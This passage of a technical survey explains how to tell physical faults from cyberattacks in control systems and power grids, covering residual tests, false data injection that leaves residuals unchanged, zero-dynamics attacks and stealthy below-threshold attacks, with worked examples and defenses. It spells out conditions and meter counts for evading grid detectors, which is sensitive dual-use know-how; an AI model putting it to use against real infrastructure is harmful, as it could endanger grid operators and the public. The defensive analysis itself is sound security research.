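This works well for a single error but can fail if several errors match. Suppose a substation feeds two lines, with line 1 carrying 20 units of power and line 2 carrying 30. At the substation, each line has its own meter and a third meter measures the total. A fourth measures line 1 at its far end. Each meter has a typical error of one unit, and losses are negligible. Now the substation meter on line 1 and the meter for the total both read 6 units too high.

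| Meter | True value | Reading | Residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, substation | 20 | 26 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Line 2, substation | 30 | 30 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Total | 50 | 56 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Line 1, far end | 20 | 20 | −3.6 | −4.6 |

The largest normalized residual belongs to the far-end meter, which is accurate. Once the operators discard it, the other three meters agree exactly, since 26 and 30 make 56, so every remaining residual is zero even though the estimate for line 1 is 6 units too high. Only two of the four meters were wrong, but their errors were consistent with each other. A faulty component that serves both meters could cause this, and so could an attacker who controls both.

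### Telling a fault from an attack by its direction

*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Tanushree Roy and Satadru Dey, 2023) uses the direction of a disturbance to label an anomaly as a fault or an attack. The system follows ẋ = Ax + Bu + η, where x is the state, u is the actuator command and η is an unknown disturbance. Sensors measure every state variable. An attacker who tampers with the actuator's commands can only produce disturbances of the form Bα, for some false command α. A fault of size f produces the disturbance Ef, where E comes from an engineering analysis of the ways the equipment can fail.

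A filter first estimates η. It runs a copy of the model and adds a correction of fixed strength that always points toward the measured state. If the correction is strong enough, the copy soon follows the measurements, and the average correction needed to keep it there equals the disturbance. Roy and Dey then calculate a score:

M(η) = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

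A positive score means a fault and a negative score means an attack. In the paper's example, B is (3, 2) and E is (2, 5), so attacks lie on the line through the origin and (3, 2), and faults lie on the line through the origin and (2, 5). A disturbance of (2, 5) is on the fault line and 3.05 away from the attack line, so it scores +3.05. A disturbance of (3, 2) is on the attack line and 2.04 away from the fault line, so it scores −2.04.

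Roy and Dey simulated one slowly growing fault and one attack that forced both state variables to a value of 1. The score had the right sign in both cases once the filter had settled, which took about 0.2 seconds for the fault. Both disturbances lay exactly on the assumed lines, so the simulations test the filter more than whether real faults and attacks follow those lines.

The method assumes that the attacker can reach only the channels in B. Suppose the attacker also controls a second actuator that pushes in the direction (0, 1). Two thirds of (3, 2) plus eleven thirds of (0, 1) is (2, 5), so the attacker can imitate the fault exactly and get a score of +3.05. Adding the second actuator to B would not solve the problem, because every disturbance would then be a possible attack, so the first distance would always be zero and no fault could get a positive score.

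It also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. With the paper's values for A, constant sensor errors of s₁ and s₂ appear in the filter's estimate as a disturbance of (30s₁, 20s₂). If poor calibration makes both sensors read 0.1 too high, the estimated disturbance is (3, 2) and the score indicates an attack, although nobody has tampered with the system. Conversely, an attacker who sends (3, 2) through the actuator can shift the estimate to (2, 5), which indicates a fault, by lowering the first sensor reading by 0.033 and raising the second by 0.15.

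The third assumption is that a fault and an attack never coincide. If (2, 5) and (3, 2) occur together, the disturbance is (5, 7), which scores +1.01, and the fault hides the attack. Two structured residuals would avoid this. The quantity 5η₁ − 2η₂ is zero for any fault on the line, and 2η₁ − 3η₂ is zero for any attack. For (5, 7) they are 11 and −11, so both causes are present. Roy and Dey's score subtracts the scaled size of one residual from that of the other, which loses the information that both are large.

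### When an attack can imitate a fault

Roy and Dey also state, as a corollary, that an attack is indistinguishable from a fault if there is a command α = B†Ef, where B† is the generalized inverse of B. This condition is too weak, because such a command exists for every fault. The formula gives the attack whose effect is closest to the fault's, which may still be far from it. For the fault (2, 5) it gives α = 16/13, which produces a disturbance of about (3.69, 2.46). This disturbance lies on the attack line and scores −2.51, so the method correctly labels it an attack.

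Exact imitation requires BB†Ef = Ef, which means that the fault's effect must lie in the range of B, the set of disturbances the attacker can produce. In the example, E would have to be a multiple of (3, 2). This is likely whenever the fault is in the actuator that the attacker controls. A valve that sticks half open and a false command to hold it half open affect the system in the same way. The score is zero if the engineers include the stuck valve among the possible faults, but if they leave it out, the method labels the stuck valve as an attack.

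Comparing data from two places can separate even these cases. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, run matching filters at the plant and at the control center. The plant's filter uses the commands that arrive and the readings that leave, while the control center's filter uses the commands the center sent and the readings it received. The difference between the two filters reveals a command that someone altered on the way, but not a stuck valve, which affects both filters equally and so cancels out.

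The full design has eight filters and four unknown-input observers, which give separate residuals for attacks on actuators, attacks on sensors, actuator faults and sensor faults. In one simulation, an attack that altered both commands and readings began at the start, an actuator fault followed at 5 seconds and a sensor fault at 10 seconds. The design identified the attack and both faults from the residuals. It allows for an attacker who knows its every detail, but assumes the attacker does not control all the links between the filters. In the simulations, the attacker controlled two of the four links.

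The labels still depend on an assumption about where attackers are. The design treats anything that changes between the plant and the control center as an attack, and anything that goes wrong inside the plant as a fault. It would therefore mislabel data corrupted by a failing network card as an attack and physical sabotage inside the plant as a fault.

In *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction by a different method. They show that tampering with commands or readings in transit has the same effect on a controlled system as adding an unknown signal to its reference input, which specifies what the system should do. The system then behaves like a healthy one given a different reference input, whereas faults in the process appear in the ordinary output residual. To detect both, they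 propose that the plant and the control center exchange combinations of input and output residuals instead of the raw commands and readings.

### Finding the feature that has shifted

Machine learning models often have no equations like those of a vehicle or a valve, but their input features usually depend on one another, and that dependence can replace a physical model. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye used it in *Feature Shift Detection* (2020) to find which sensors in a network an attacker had taken over. They assumed that the attacker controls only some sensors and cannot see the rest. The attacker's best strategy is then to replay plausible data, such as yesterday's recording, so that each sensor's own distribution looks normal.

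Their test asks whether the distribution of one sensor's readings, given all the other readings, has changed. It fits one probability model p to old data and another, q, to new data. For each sensor j, it then averages the squared difference between two slopes:

∂ log p(x) / ∂xⱼ − ∂ log q(x) / ∂xⱼ

The slope is how quickly the log probability changes as sensor j's reading changes and the others stay fixed, so it depends only on the distribution of that reading given the others. A single calculation gives the slopes for all sensors, which makes the method fast.

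With two sensors, the test can show that their relation has broken but not which sensor is false, because the statistic is the same for both. Suppose instead there are three sensors, with normally distributed readings and a correlation of 0.8 between each pair. Replacing one breaks its correlation with both others, while each of the others loses only one correlation. The statistic for the false sensor is then about 3.6 times as large as for either of the others.

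Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors and attacked one by shuffling its readings. The table shows how well the test identified the attacked sensor. Mutual information measures how much the other sensors reveal about a chosen one. Precision is the share of alarms that identified the right sensor, and recall is the share of attacks in which the test identified it.

| Mutual information | Precision | Recall |
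|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A test that checked each sensor separately found essentially none of these attacks, because shuffling does not change a sensor's own distribution. Attacks on three sensors at once were harder to locate, with precision and recall usually below 0.75 even though the number of attacked sensors was given.

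Natural shift caused much more trouble. On real data about household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths, the ordinary version of the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. Kulinski and colleagues therefore set thresholds that allowed for normal changes over time. The test then detected 9% of attacks in the energy data, 2% in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. When they shuffled the data to remove the natural trends, the same method detected 96%, 100% and 83%.

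A more flexible probability model raised detection on the energy data to 63%, but it identified the right sensor in only about 4% of attacks. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions it is difficult, and sometimes impossible, to determine whether a shift is benign or adversarial. They also warn that an attacker who controls several related sensors can change them together and defeat the test.

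Later work, such as the causal system maps of Leest and colleagues, also uses knowledge of how the data reach the model, which brings it closer to the engineers' practice of listing components and their effects.

### From a channel to an intention

All these methods identify a channel, such as a sensor, an actuator, a network link or a feature. To infer intent, an investigator also needs to know who can change what passes through it. Suppose thermometer A sends its readings over the internet and thermometer B is wired to a panel in a locked room. If the residuals point to B, a fault is more likely than tampering, unless someone could get into the room. If they point to A, either is possible. If both thermometers show the same warming, a remote attacker cannot have faked it by altering readings, but someone may still have caused it deliberately by opening the door.

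Physical evidence that an attacker cannot fake is especially useful. Roy and Dey cite earlier research on power grids in which attackers tripped protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line after a short circuit. A real short circuit also produces a surge of current. An attacker who can only send commands to the relay can imitate the disconnection but not the surge, so measuring the current distinguishes an attack from a real short circuit.

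The bank can apply the same reasoning to its fraud classifier. Its own database calculates the age of each account, so if only that feature has shifted and every age has dropped to zero, a failed database job is a much more likely cause than thieves. But anyone with a card can choose payment amounts, so if the shift is in the amounts, the bank knows which feature shifted but still cannot tell whether concertgoers or thieves caused it.

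## False data in power grids that leaves the residual unchanged

In the substation example, two false readings led the operators to discard an accurate meter, but the residuals still raised an alarm. In 2009 Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid the alarm with what they called a false data injection attack. An attacker who knows how a grid's readings depend on one another can alter several together, leaving the residual unchanged while moving the estimate by any amount. Engineers already knew that mistakes in a grid's recorded layout could escape the residual test, but nobody had systematically worked out how an attacker could exploit that weakness.

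### Why the residual stays the same

Suppose an attacker adds an amount to each reading, and let a be the list of these amounts. The control center then receives z + a instead of z. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the weighted least-squares estimate becomes:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The estimate moves by exactly c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The residual becomes:

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

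This is the residual the control center would have calculated without the attack. Since every entry is the same, any test on the residual, including the chi-squared test and the largest normalized residual test, gives the same result. In the 1980s, engineers developed methods for finding several bad meters whose errors match, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods start with the same residual test and look for bad meters only after it raises an alarm.

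Conversely, any list of errors a that leaves the residual unchanged has the form Hc. Let K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW. The errors change the residual by a − HKa, so if that change is zero, a = HKa, which is Hc with c = Ka. Errors of this form are the undetectable directions of the residual, and there are as many independent ones as there are unknown state variables.

When three meters measure one voltage, the only error that leaves the residuals unchanged is an equal error on all three. Suppose the true voltage is 10 and the meters read 10.4, 9.7 and 10.2. The estimate is their mean, 10.1, and the residuals are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. If an attacker adds 6 to every reading, the estimate becomes 16.1 and the residuals are still 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. With perfect meters, the same attack would make every reading 16, and the residuals would be zero even though the estimate is wrong by 6.

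### A false change that matches a real one

If the voltage really rose by 6, accurate meters with the same noise would also read 16.4, 15.7 and 16.2. False data can match a real change in this way on any grid that follows z = Hx + e. If the state really changes by c, accurate meters read H(x + c) + e. If the state stays the same and an attacker adds Hc to the readings, the result is Hx + e + Hc, which equals H(x + c) + e. The residual test therefore misses exactly those falsifications that look like a legitimate change of state.

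The likelihood ratio between a real rise of 6 and a false one is 1, so the readings give no reason to prefer either explanation. The operators have to rely on how often the voltage really rises that much, how often anyone falsifies readings, and information from other sources. An attacker can also hide a real change with the same method. If the voltage falls to 4 and the attacker adds 6 to each reading, the control center sees normal readings.

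Engineers design the residual so that changes in the grid's state cancel out. Otherwise, ordinary changes in electricity demand would raise an alarm, such as every evening when people start cooking. False data that imitates a change of state also cancels out, so a different threshold would not help.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, generalize this by defining an attack as undetectable if the grid could produce the same measurements in some normal operating condition. Their equations treat a sensor failure and an attacker's corruption of sensor readings as the same kind of disturbance, so the definition depends only on the measurements, not on anyone's intent.

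### How few meters are enough

An attacker doesn't always need to tamper with every meter. The substation had two meters on line 1, one on line 2 and one for the total. If line 2 really carried 6 more units, only the line 2 meter and the total meter would read higher. An attacker who adds 6 to both readings therefore leaves the residual unchanged, and it looks to the control center as if customers on line 2 are using more power.

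Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The four smaller grids represent parts of a power system in the American Midwest in the early 1960s. The simulated meters measured the power entering or leaving the grid at every bus and the flow on every line. In all five grids, an attacker needed to tamper with only four meters to cause some undetected error. The table gives more results for the 300-bus grid, which has 1,122 meters.

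| Attacker's aim | Meters under the attacker's control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any undetected error | Chosen by the attacker | 4 meters were enough |
| Any undetected error | A random 30% | Possible in about 60% of trials |
| Any undetected error | A random 40% or more | Almost always possible |
| A chosen error in one state variable, with no effect on the others | Chosen by the attacker | Usually about 10 meters, always fewer than 40 |
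| A chosen error in one state variable, with any effect on the others | Chosen by the attacker | At most 27 meters |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables, with no effect on the others | Chosen by the attacker | 55 to 140 meters |

The number four comes from the layout of the grids. If a town lies at the end of a single line, its voltage angle affects only the flow readings at the two ends of that line and the power readings at the two buses it connects. False values for these four readings can make it look as if the town uses 20 megawatts more than it does and the neighboring bus 20 megawatts less. Every other meter in the grid would read the same if this were true.

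A larger grid is therefore no safer in this respect. The 300-bus grid has almost four readings for every unknown. That redundancy helps expose a single faulty meter, but not errors that are consistent with each other. The random trials show that access to particular meters matters more than access to many. With access to 30% of meters, the attacker succeeded in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid.

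These simulations show that consistent errors exist and that a computer can find them quickly. They start with an attacker who already has the needed access and knowledge, and they do not model how control center staff would react.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. H changes often, because equipment goes out of service for maintenance or fails unexpectedly. Normally only the control center has the current version.

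An attack based on an outdated model of the grid can be detected. Suppose staff have replaced the third voltage meter with one that reports twice the voltage, so that a voltage of 10 gives readings of 10, 10 and 20. An attacker who doesn't know this and adds 6 to each reading produces 16, 16 and 26. The best estimate of the voltage is now 14, which implies readings of 14, 14 and 28. The residuals are 2, 2 and −2, and the sum of their squares is 12, well above the threshold of 5.99.

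Later researchers have tried to relax this requirement. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) studies the limits of "blind" attacks, which extract the necessary information from ordinary measurements. It calls these attacks the most realistic threat to a modern grid, because they need little information and grid companies protect their system data well. It then uses those limits to derive advice for planning and protecting grids.

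The attacker also needs to change readings before the control center uses them, either at the meters or in transit. Many meters are in physically protected substations. Old equipment makes tampering in transit easier, according to Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*. Many communication protocols still in use cannot verify who sent a message, so a forged measurement can appear to come from a trusted device.

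Even a successful attack changes only an estimate, so the damage depends on how operators respond. Liu and colleagues note that experienced staff may spot something odd. Grid companies also usually run their networks so that losing any one major component does not overload the rest, a rule known as N-1 reliability. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) argues that this rule makes it hard for false data to cause physical consequences.

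In their 2009 paper, Liu and colleagues warned of catastrophic effects such as blackouts over large areas. In their 2011 article, however, they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

### Protecting a basic set of meters

If the attacker can't reach one of the three voltage meters, they can no longer add 6 to every reading. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed that, in general, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient. This is a minimal set of readings from which the control center could calculate the whole state.

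An undetectable attack must leave the protected readings unchanged, so by the theorem, the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero. If the protected readings determine the state, only c = 0 satisfies this condition, and no undetectable attack is possible. Otherwise, some nonzero c also satisfies it, and the attacker can use it.

A basic set has as many meters as there are unknowns, so it needs one of the three voltage meters, two meters at the substation and about 300 in the 300-bus grid, where the attacker needs only four. The choice of meters also matters. If both meters on line 1 of the substation were protected, an attacker could still raise the readings for line 2 and the total. Bobba and colleagues also consider checking some state variables independently, which can replace some of the protected meters.

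Protection lets the operators detect an attack, but they may still misidentify which readings are false. Suppose the true voltage is 10, the first meter is protected and an attacker adds 6 to the other two. The readings are 10, 16 and 16, which gives an estimate of 14 and residuals of −4, 2 and 2. Their squares add to 24, so the test raises an alarm. Operators who follow the usual rule of discarding the reading with the largest residual will remove the first meter's, which is the only accurate one. The estimate then becomes 16, the residuals become zero, and the alarm stops.

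The operators can avoid this mistake by giving the protected meter more weight in their diagnosis, but a meter protected against tampering can still break down. The readings 10, 16 and 16 would also occur if the voltage were 16 and the first meter were faulty. If such faults occurred once in ten years and attacks on the other two meters once in a hundred years, a fault would be ten times as likely as an attack. The protected meter ensures that the operators see a conflict, but they need to know about faults and attackers to resolve it.

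Protection also costs money and takes time. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues list digital signatures, which let the receiver verify where a message came from, among the standard controls against false data. But they note that older devices often lack the computing power for encryption or authentication, and that staff may have to travel to remote sites to renew the certificates that prove a device's identity.

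### Phasor measurement units

A phasor measurement unit measures voltage and current, including their phase angles, and timestamps each reading precisely with a satellite clock. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that North America has more than 2,500 of these units, each producing 30 to 60 readings a second. Since state estimation has to infer voltage angles from power flows, a device that measures the angles directly is a natural candidate for protection.

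*Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) describes Kim and Tong's scheme for placing secure phasor measurement units (PMUs) so that they both determine the grid's state and prevent false data attacks. The paper objects that PMUs are expensive, so companies install them at only some buses, and that the scheme fails if the attacker can alter the PMUs' data.

An attacker can distort a phasor measurement unit's readings by interfering with its clock. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe experiments in which researchers sent a false GPS signal to the antenna that supplies the unit's time. A timing error of a few microseconds was enough to push the unit's phase error beyond the limit in the applicable standards. At 60 cycles per second, each microsecond shifts the measured angle by about 0.02 degrees. The attacker doesn't need to break into the unit or the network, so encrypting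 the unit's messages would not prevent the error.

A trusted angle helps more if the operators also use the grid's behavior over time. For the 14-bus grid, Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that a monitor that models the grid's dynamics can detect false data attacks on the measurements with just one exactly measured angle. Their proof assumes a correct model and noiseless measurements.

### Using knowledge of likely states

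The residual test treats all states of the grid as equally plausible, but operators know from experience that some are rare. In *On Malicious Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Kosut, Jia and colleagues (2010) use this knowledge in a Bayesian framework, which assigns a probability to each possible state before any readings arrive. An attacker then faces a tradeoff between causing a larger error in the estimate and avoiding detection.

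For example, suppose past records show that the voltage varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. With meter noise included, the average of three accurate readings has a standard deviation of about 2.1. That average would differ from 10 by 6 or more only about once in 250 times, so a false rise of 6 is now suspicious. A false rise of 3 would not stand out, because accurate averages differ from 10 by at least that much about 15% of the time.

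This test also raises an alarm when the voltage really rises by 6, because it measures how unusual a state is. Natural shift produces unusual states too, for instance in a heat wave or after a large factory opens. With the residual test, a change in demand never causes a false alarm as long as the model of the grid is correct. Adding knowledge of likely states lets operators detect some attacks that the residual test misses, but it also causes false alarms during natural shifts.

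Machine learning detectors that learn normal operation from past readings take the same approach. They can be very accurate on the attacks they were trained for. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on normal readings and attacks of the 2009 type. On new attacks of that type, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00. The normal readings for training and testing came from the same pool of simulated cases, so these scores do not measure how many false alarms a lasting change in demand would cause.

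Training data is another weak point. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) observes that real attacks are "rare and concealed", and that experiments on physical test equipment cover only a small part of what attackers could do. Developers therefore train detectors largely on simulated attacks, and these detectors may miss attacks generated in other ways.

### Nonlinear models

The theorem of 2009 assumes the linear approximation, which engineers call the DC model. In the full AC model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for an undetectable attack:

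a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

The proof for the nonlinear case is as short as the one for the linear case. The control center receives z + h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). Subtracting h(x̂ + c), the readings expected for the false state x̂ + c, leaves z − h(x̂), which is the original residual. The false state therefore fits the false readings as well as the original estimate fitted the real ones, and the best fit to the false readings is at least as good.

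The nonlinear condition is harder to meet because it contains x̂, so the attacker has to know the control center's current estimate as well as the layout of the grid. Suppose one meter measures a voltage of 10 and another measures the power in a heater, which in suitable units is the square of the voltage, or 100. To fake a rise in voltage to 16, the attacker has to raise the power reading to 256. The linear approximation at a voltage of 10 gives only 220. An attacker who uses the right formula but believes the voltage is 9 adds 144 instead of 156, so the power reading becomes 244.

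The linear approximation is much more accurate for small changes. To fake a rise from 10 to 10.5, the attacker needs a power reading of 110.25, and the approximation gives 110. Meter noise of one unit would hide the difference. An attacker with only a linear model can therefore fake small changes, but large ones are likely to increase the residual.

El Mrabet and Ranganathan also conclude from earlier research that the nonlinearity helps the operator. They think it is difficult in practice for an attacker to obtain the same estimate as the operator, although other researchers have derived conditions under which an imperfect attack still goes undetected.

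Physical laws also limit what an attacker can falsify. At a bus where nobody supplies or uses power, the flows on the connected lines must add up to zero. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that false readings must satisfy this rule inside the area under attack, and that buses with nonzero supply or demand must surround the area. The control center knows the zero without measuring it, so it can use that value as a reading that no attacker can alter.

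### Residuals that are too small

Attackers who can train a neural network on past readings may not need the equations that model the grid. They replace the readings on their way to the control center with the network's output. Liu, Wu and Liu tested three published methods of this kind on AC versions of the 14-bus and 118-bus grids.

The standard residual test detected between 1% and 5% of these attacks, which is no better than its false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. Classifiers trained on the older type of attack also did poorly on the new ones. One kind scored zero on all of them, and the best kind had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.69.

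However, the residuals of the false readings were far too small. In the 118-bus grid, the median sum of squared residuals was about 355 in normal operation and between 8 and 16 under attack. A network trained to minimize its squared error learns to output the average of whatever it cannot predict, including the noise of individual meters, so its readings agree with each other more closely than real ones do.

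Operators can use this to check readings such as those from the three voltage meters. Real readings might be 16.4, 15.7 and 16.2, while a network might produce 16.0 three times. With two degrees of freedom, noise gives a sum of squares below 0.05 in only 2.5% of cases, so perfect agreement is suspicious. Liu, Wu and Liu used a two-sided test, which raises an alarm if the sum is unusually large or small. It detected 89% to 99% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

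Most general-purpose outlier detectors would miss this sign, because they flag data far from the normal cases and these residuals are close to the center. Liu, Wu and Liu tried three such detectors on the residuals, and they flagged at most 6% of the attacks, about the same as the share of normal readings they flagged.

Unlike detectors that learn the usual pattern of demand, the two-sided test would not be set off by a heat wave, because real changes of state still cancel out of the residual. An unusually small residual is also some evidence of manipulation, since most faults make readings disagree more, but it can have innocent causes, such as software that fills gaps in the data with calculated values.

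The test depends on an accurate description of the noise. When Liu, Wu and Liu tried four other kinds of noise, including noise correlated between meters, detection fell to between 70% and 88%. They also did not consider adaptive attackers. The test does not work against the original 2009 attack, which adds Hc to the real readings and so keeps their real noise.

### Attacks on record

No well-documented attack on a power grid appears to have used false readings designed to leave the residual unchanged. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine broke into the control systems of three distribution companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 people, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2025). A year later, the Industroyer malware sent valid commands to open breakers and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. It also attacked the relays that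 protect the grid and erased data operators needed to restore power.

Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe two other cases. In 2019 a denial-of-service attack on the American energy company sPower made its firewalls restart repeatedly, which interrupted communication for more than 12 hours. Operators could not see 500 megawatts of generation, but nobody lost power. The Dragonfly campaign, which began in 2011, collected the configurations of energy companies' control systems and later gained access to operational systems in the United States and Europe without disrupting them. Dragonfly shows that attackers can obtain at least some of the configuration data that Liu and colleagues considered hard to get.

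Some papers, such as *A Language for Modelling False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2021), call the 2015 blackout a false data injection attack, using the term broadly for any attack that alters a system's data to change its behavior. Accounts of the incident, however, describe commands to breakers, and the consequences were obvious at once. In the simulations in *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023), operators immediately notice the effects of Industroyer but not those of a stealthy false data attack.

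The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the method. A blackout leads to an investigation, which might uncover false readings, so successful attacks with serious consequences are probably rare or nonexistent. But an attack that only shifted an estimate for a few hours would have raised no alarm, and the stored readings would look like those from a day when demand really changed.

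## Attacks hidden in a system's dynamics or noise, and active tests for them

The residual test on a power grid uses readings from a single moment, so it passes any readings that some state of the grid could produce. A monitor that tracks a system over time can also reject changes that the system could not make. If every thermometer in a cold store jumps by 6 degrees within a second, the readings are consistent with each other, but no cold store warms that fast. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out how much tracking over time helps and which attacks still go undetected.

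### What a monitor gains by watching over time

They compare three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks the readings from each moment separately. A dynamic monitor uses a model of how the system changes over time to compare readings from different moments. An active monitor does the same but also adds its own signal to the system. They assume the attacker knows the system's equations and its full state, and can alter both the readings and the physical system, for example by switching on a pump. The analysis leaves out noise.

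A static monitor can never detect an attack that changes only the physical system, because the system moves from one possible state to another and the meters measure the new state accurately. As the previous section explained, a static monitor also misses false readings that match a change of state, whereas a dynamic monitor with one exact angle measurement detects every attack on the readings of the 14-bus grid. The grid's dynamics link that angle to every generator and bus, so the dynamic monitor can follow the angle over time to calculate the whole state, and from that what every other meter should read.

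An attack goes undetected by a dynamic monitor only if the readings match, at every moment, what the system could produce from some starting state without an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the attack excites only the system's zero dynamics, which are internal movements that its sensors do not register.

### Zero dynamics in a system with two states

Suppose the cold store has a front room with a thermometer and a back room without one. A heat pump takes heat out of the front room and releases it into the back room, along with the heat of its own motor. Let x₁ and x₂ be how many degrees warmer than normal the front and back rooms are, and let u be how much harder than normal the pump is working. From one hour to the next:

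x₁(k+1) = 0.7x₁(k) + 0.2x₂(k) − u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.2x₁(k) + 0.8x₂(k) + 1.5u(k)

If the pump runs normally, both rooms gradually return to their usual temperatures. Suppose the back room is 1 degree too warm and an attacker controls the pump. Heat leaking from the back room would warm the front room by 0.2 degrees, so the attacker sets u to 0.2 to cancel the leak. The back room keeps 0.8 degrees of its extra warmth and gains 0.3 from the pump, so it is now 1.1 degrees too warm. In the next hour the attacker sets u to 0.22, and continues to match the leak each hour after that. The back room's excess grows by 10% an hour while the front thermometer shows no change. After 24 hours the back room is almost 10 degrees too warm.

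To find such attacks in any linear system, engineers look for a growth factor λ, a hidden state θ and an attack g that satisfy two equations, given here in the form that Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) use in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*:

(λI − A)θ = Bg and Cθ + Dg = 0

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, C describes what the sensors measure, B describes how the attack enters the state, and D describes how it enters the readings. The attack at step k is gλᵏ. Engineers call λ a zero of the system because an input that grows by this factor can produce an output of zero. In the cold store, λ is 1.1, θ is (0, 1) and g is 0.2.

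The damage depends on λ. Eslami and Khorasani (2025), in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication*, explain that the hidden effect fades if the zeros are stable and grows without limit if they are not. They give the flight control of fighter aircraft as an example of unstable zeros. In the pump example, a duct that carried two thirds of the pump's heat outdoors would cut the heat reaching the back room from 1.5 units to 0.5. The growth factor would then be 0.9, so the hidden warmth would shrink by 10% an hour.

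The attacker can also start the same series of commands when both rooms are at their normal temperatures. The front thermometer then falls by up to 0.36 degrees and recovers, exactly as it would if the back room had started 1 degree too cold and nobody had interfered. Operators who have never measured the back room cannot rule out that explanation. An attack a tenth as large lowers the front reading by less than 0.04 degrees, which thermometer noise would hide, and does the same damage about a day later.

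Knowing the starting state therefore helps. Chen and colleagues give the example of a remote-controlled vehicle, whose speed must be zero before anyone switches it on. A monitor that knows the whole starting state can detect the attack on the cold store, at least when there is no noise. Chen and colleagues show that some attacks on other systems remain hidden even from such a monitor.

An attack can stay hidden from the sensors if the attacker can influence the system in two ways and make the effects cancel out there. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a grid with three generators and six buses, in which the monitor measured only the first generator's angle and frequency. The attacker interfered at two buses, and both disturbances could reach the first generator only through a single bus, so the attacker could use one to cancel the other at that bus. The second and third generators became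 unstable while the first ran normally.

The choice of sensors matters as much as their number. If the monitor instead measures the first generator's angle and the voltage angle at a particular bus, the two disturbances can no longer cancel out in this way. The grid still has zeros, so some attacks remain undetectable if the starting state is unknown. But these zeros are stable, so the hidden effects fade.

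Identifying the components under attack is harder than detecting an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor can always identify k compromised components only if it can detect every attack on up to 2k components. When three meters measure the same voltage, an attack must alter all three to be undetectable. A monitor can therefore identify one false meter but not always two, which is why operators discarded the accurate meter when they saw the readings 10, 16 and 16 in the previous section. The same equations describe accidental failures, so the rule also limits how many faulty components a monitor can always identify.

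### Keeping an attack below the alarm threshold

Noise gives attackers another place to hide. Since every monitor tolerates small residuals, an attacker can add errors that are too small to raise an alarm. Liu and colleagues calculated how far such errors can move the estimate of a grid's state if the attacker does not control enough meters to leave the residual unchanged:

largest error = τₐ√μ

Here τₐ is the part of the alarm threshold left after accounting for ordinary noise, measured on the scale of the square root of the sum of squared residuals. μ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the attack's effect on the estimate with its effect on the residual.

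When three meters measure one voltage, the 5% threshold is √5.99, or 2.45. An attacker who controls one meter can move the estimate by 0.41 for each unit added to the residual. If the other readings contain no noise, the estimate moves by about 1.0 before the test raises an alarm. An attacker with two meters can move it by about 2.0, and an attacker with all three can move it by any amount. The formula assumes that noise and false data combine in the worst way for the attacker. An attacker who sees the noise first can sometimes add a larger error by choosing a moment when the noise partly cancels the false data.

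Small errors can accumulate over time. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) study attackers who know the system and the monitor completely and can replace every reading. At each step, these attackers send the monitor's forecast plus the largest error that raises no alarm.

In the cold store example from the section on residuals, the innovations had a variance of 2 and the chi-squared test had a threshold of 3.84. An attacker can therefore report a temperature just under 2.8 degrees above the forecast every hour without raising an alarm. The Kalman filter corrects its estimate by half of each innovation, so the estimate rises by almost 1.4 degrees an hour.

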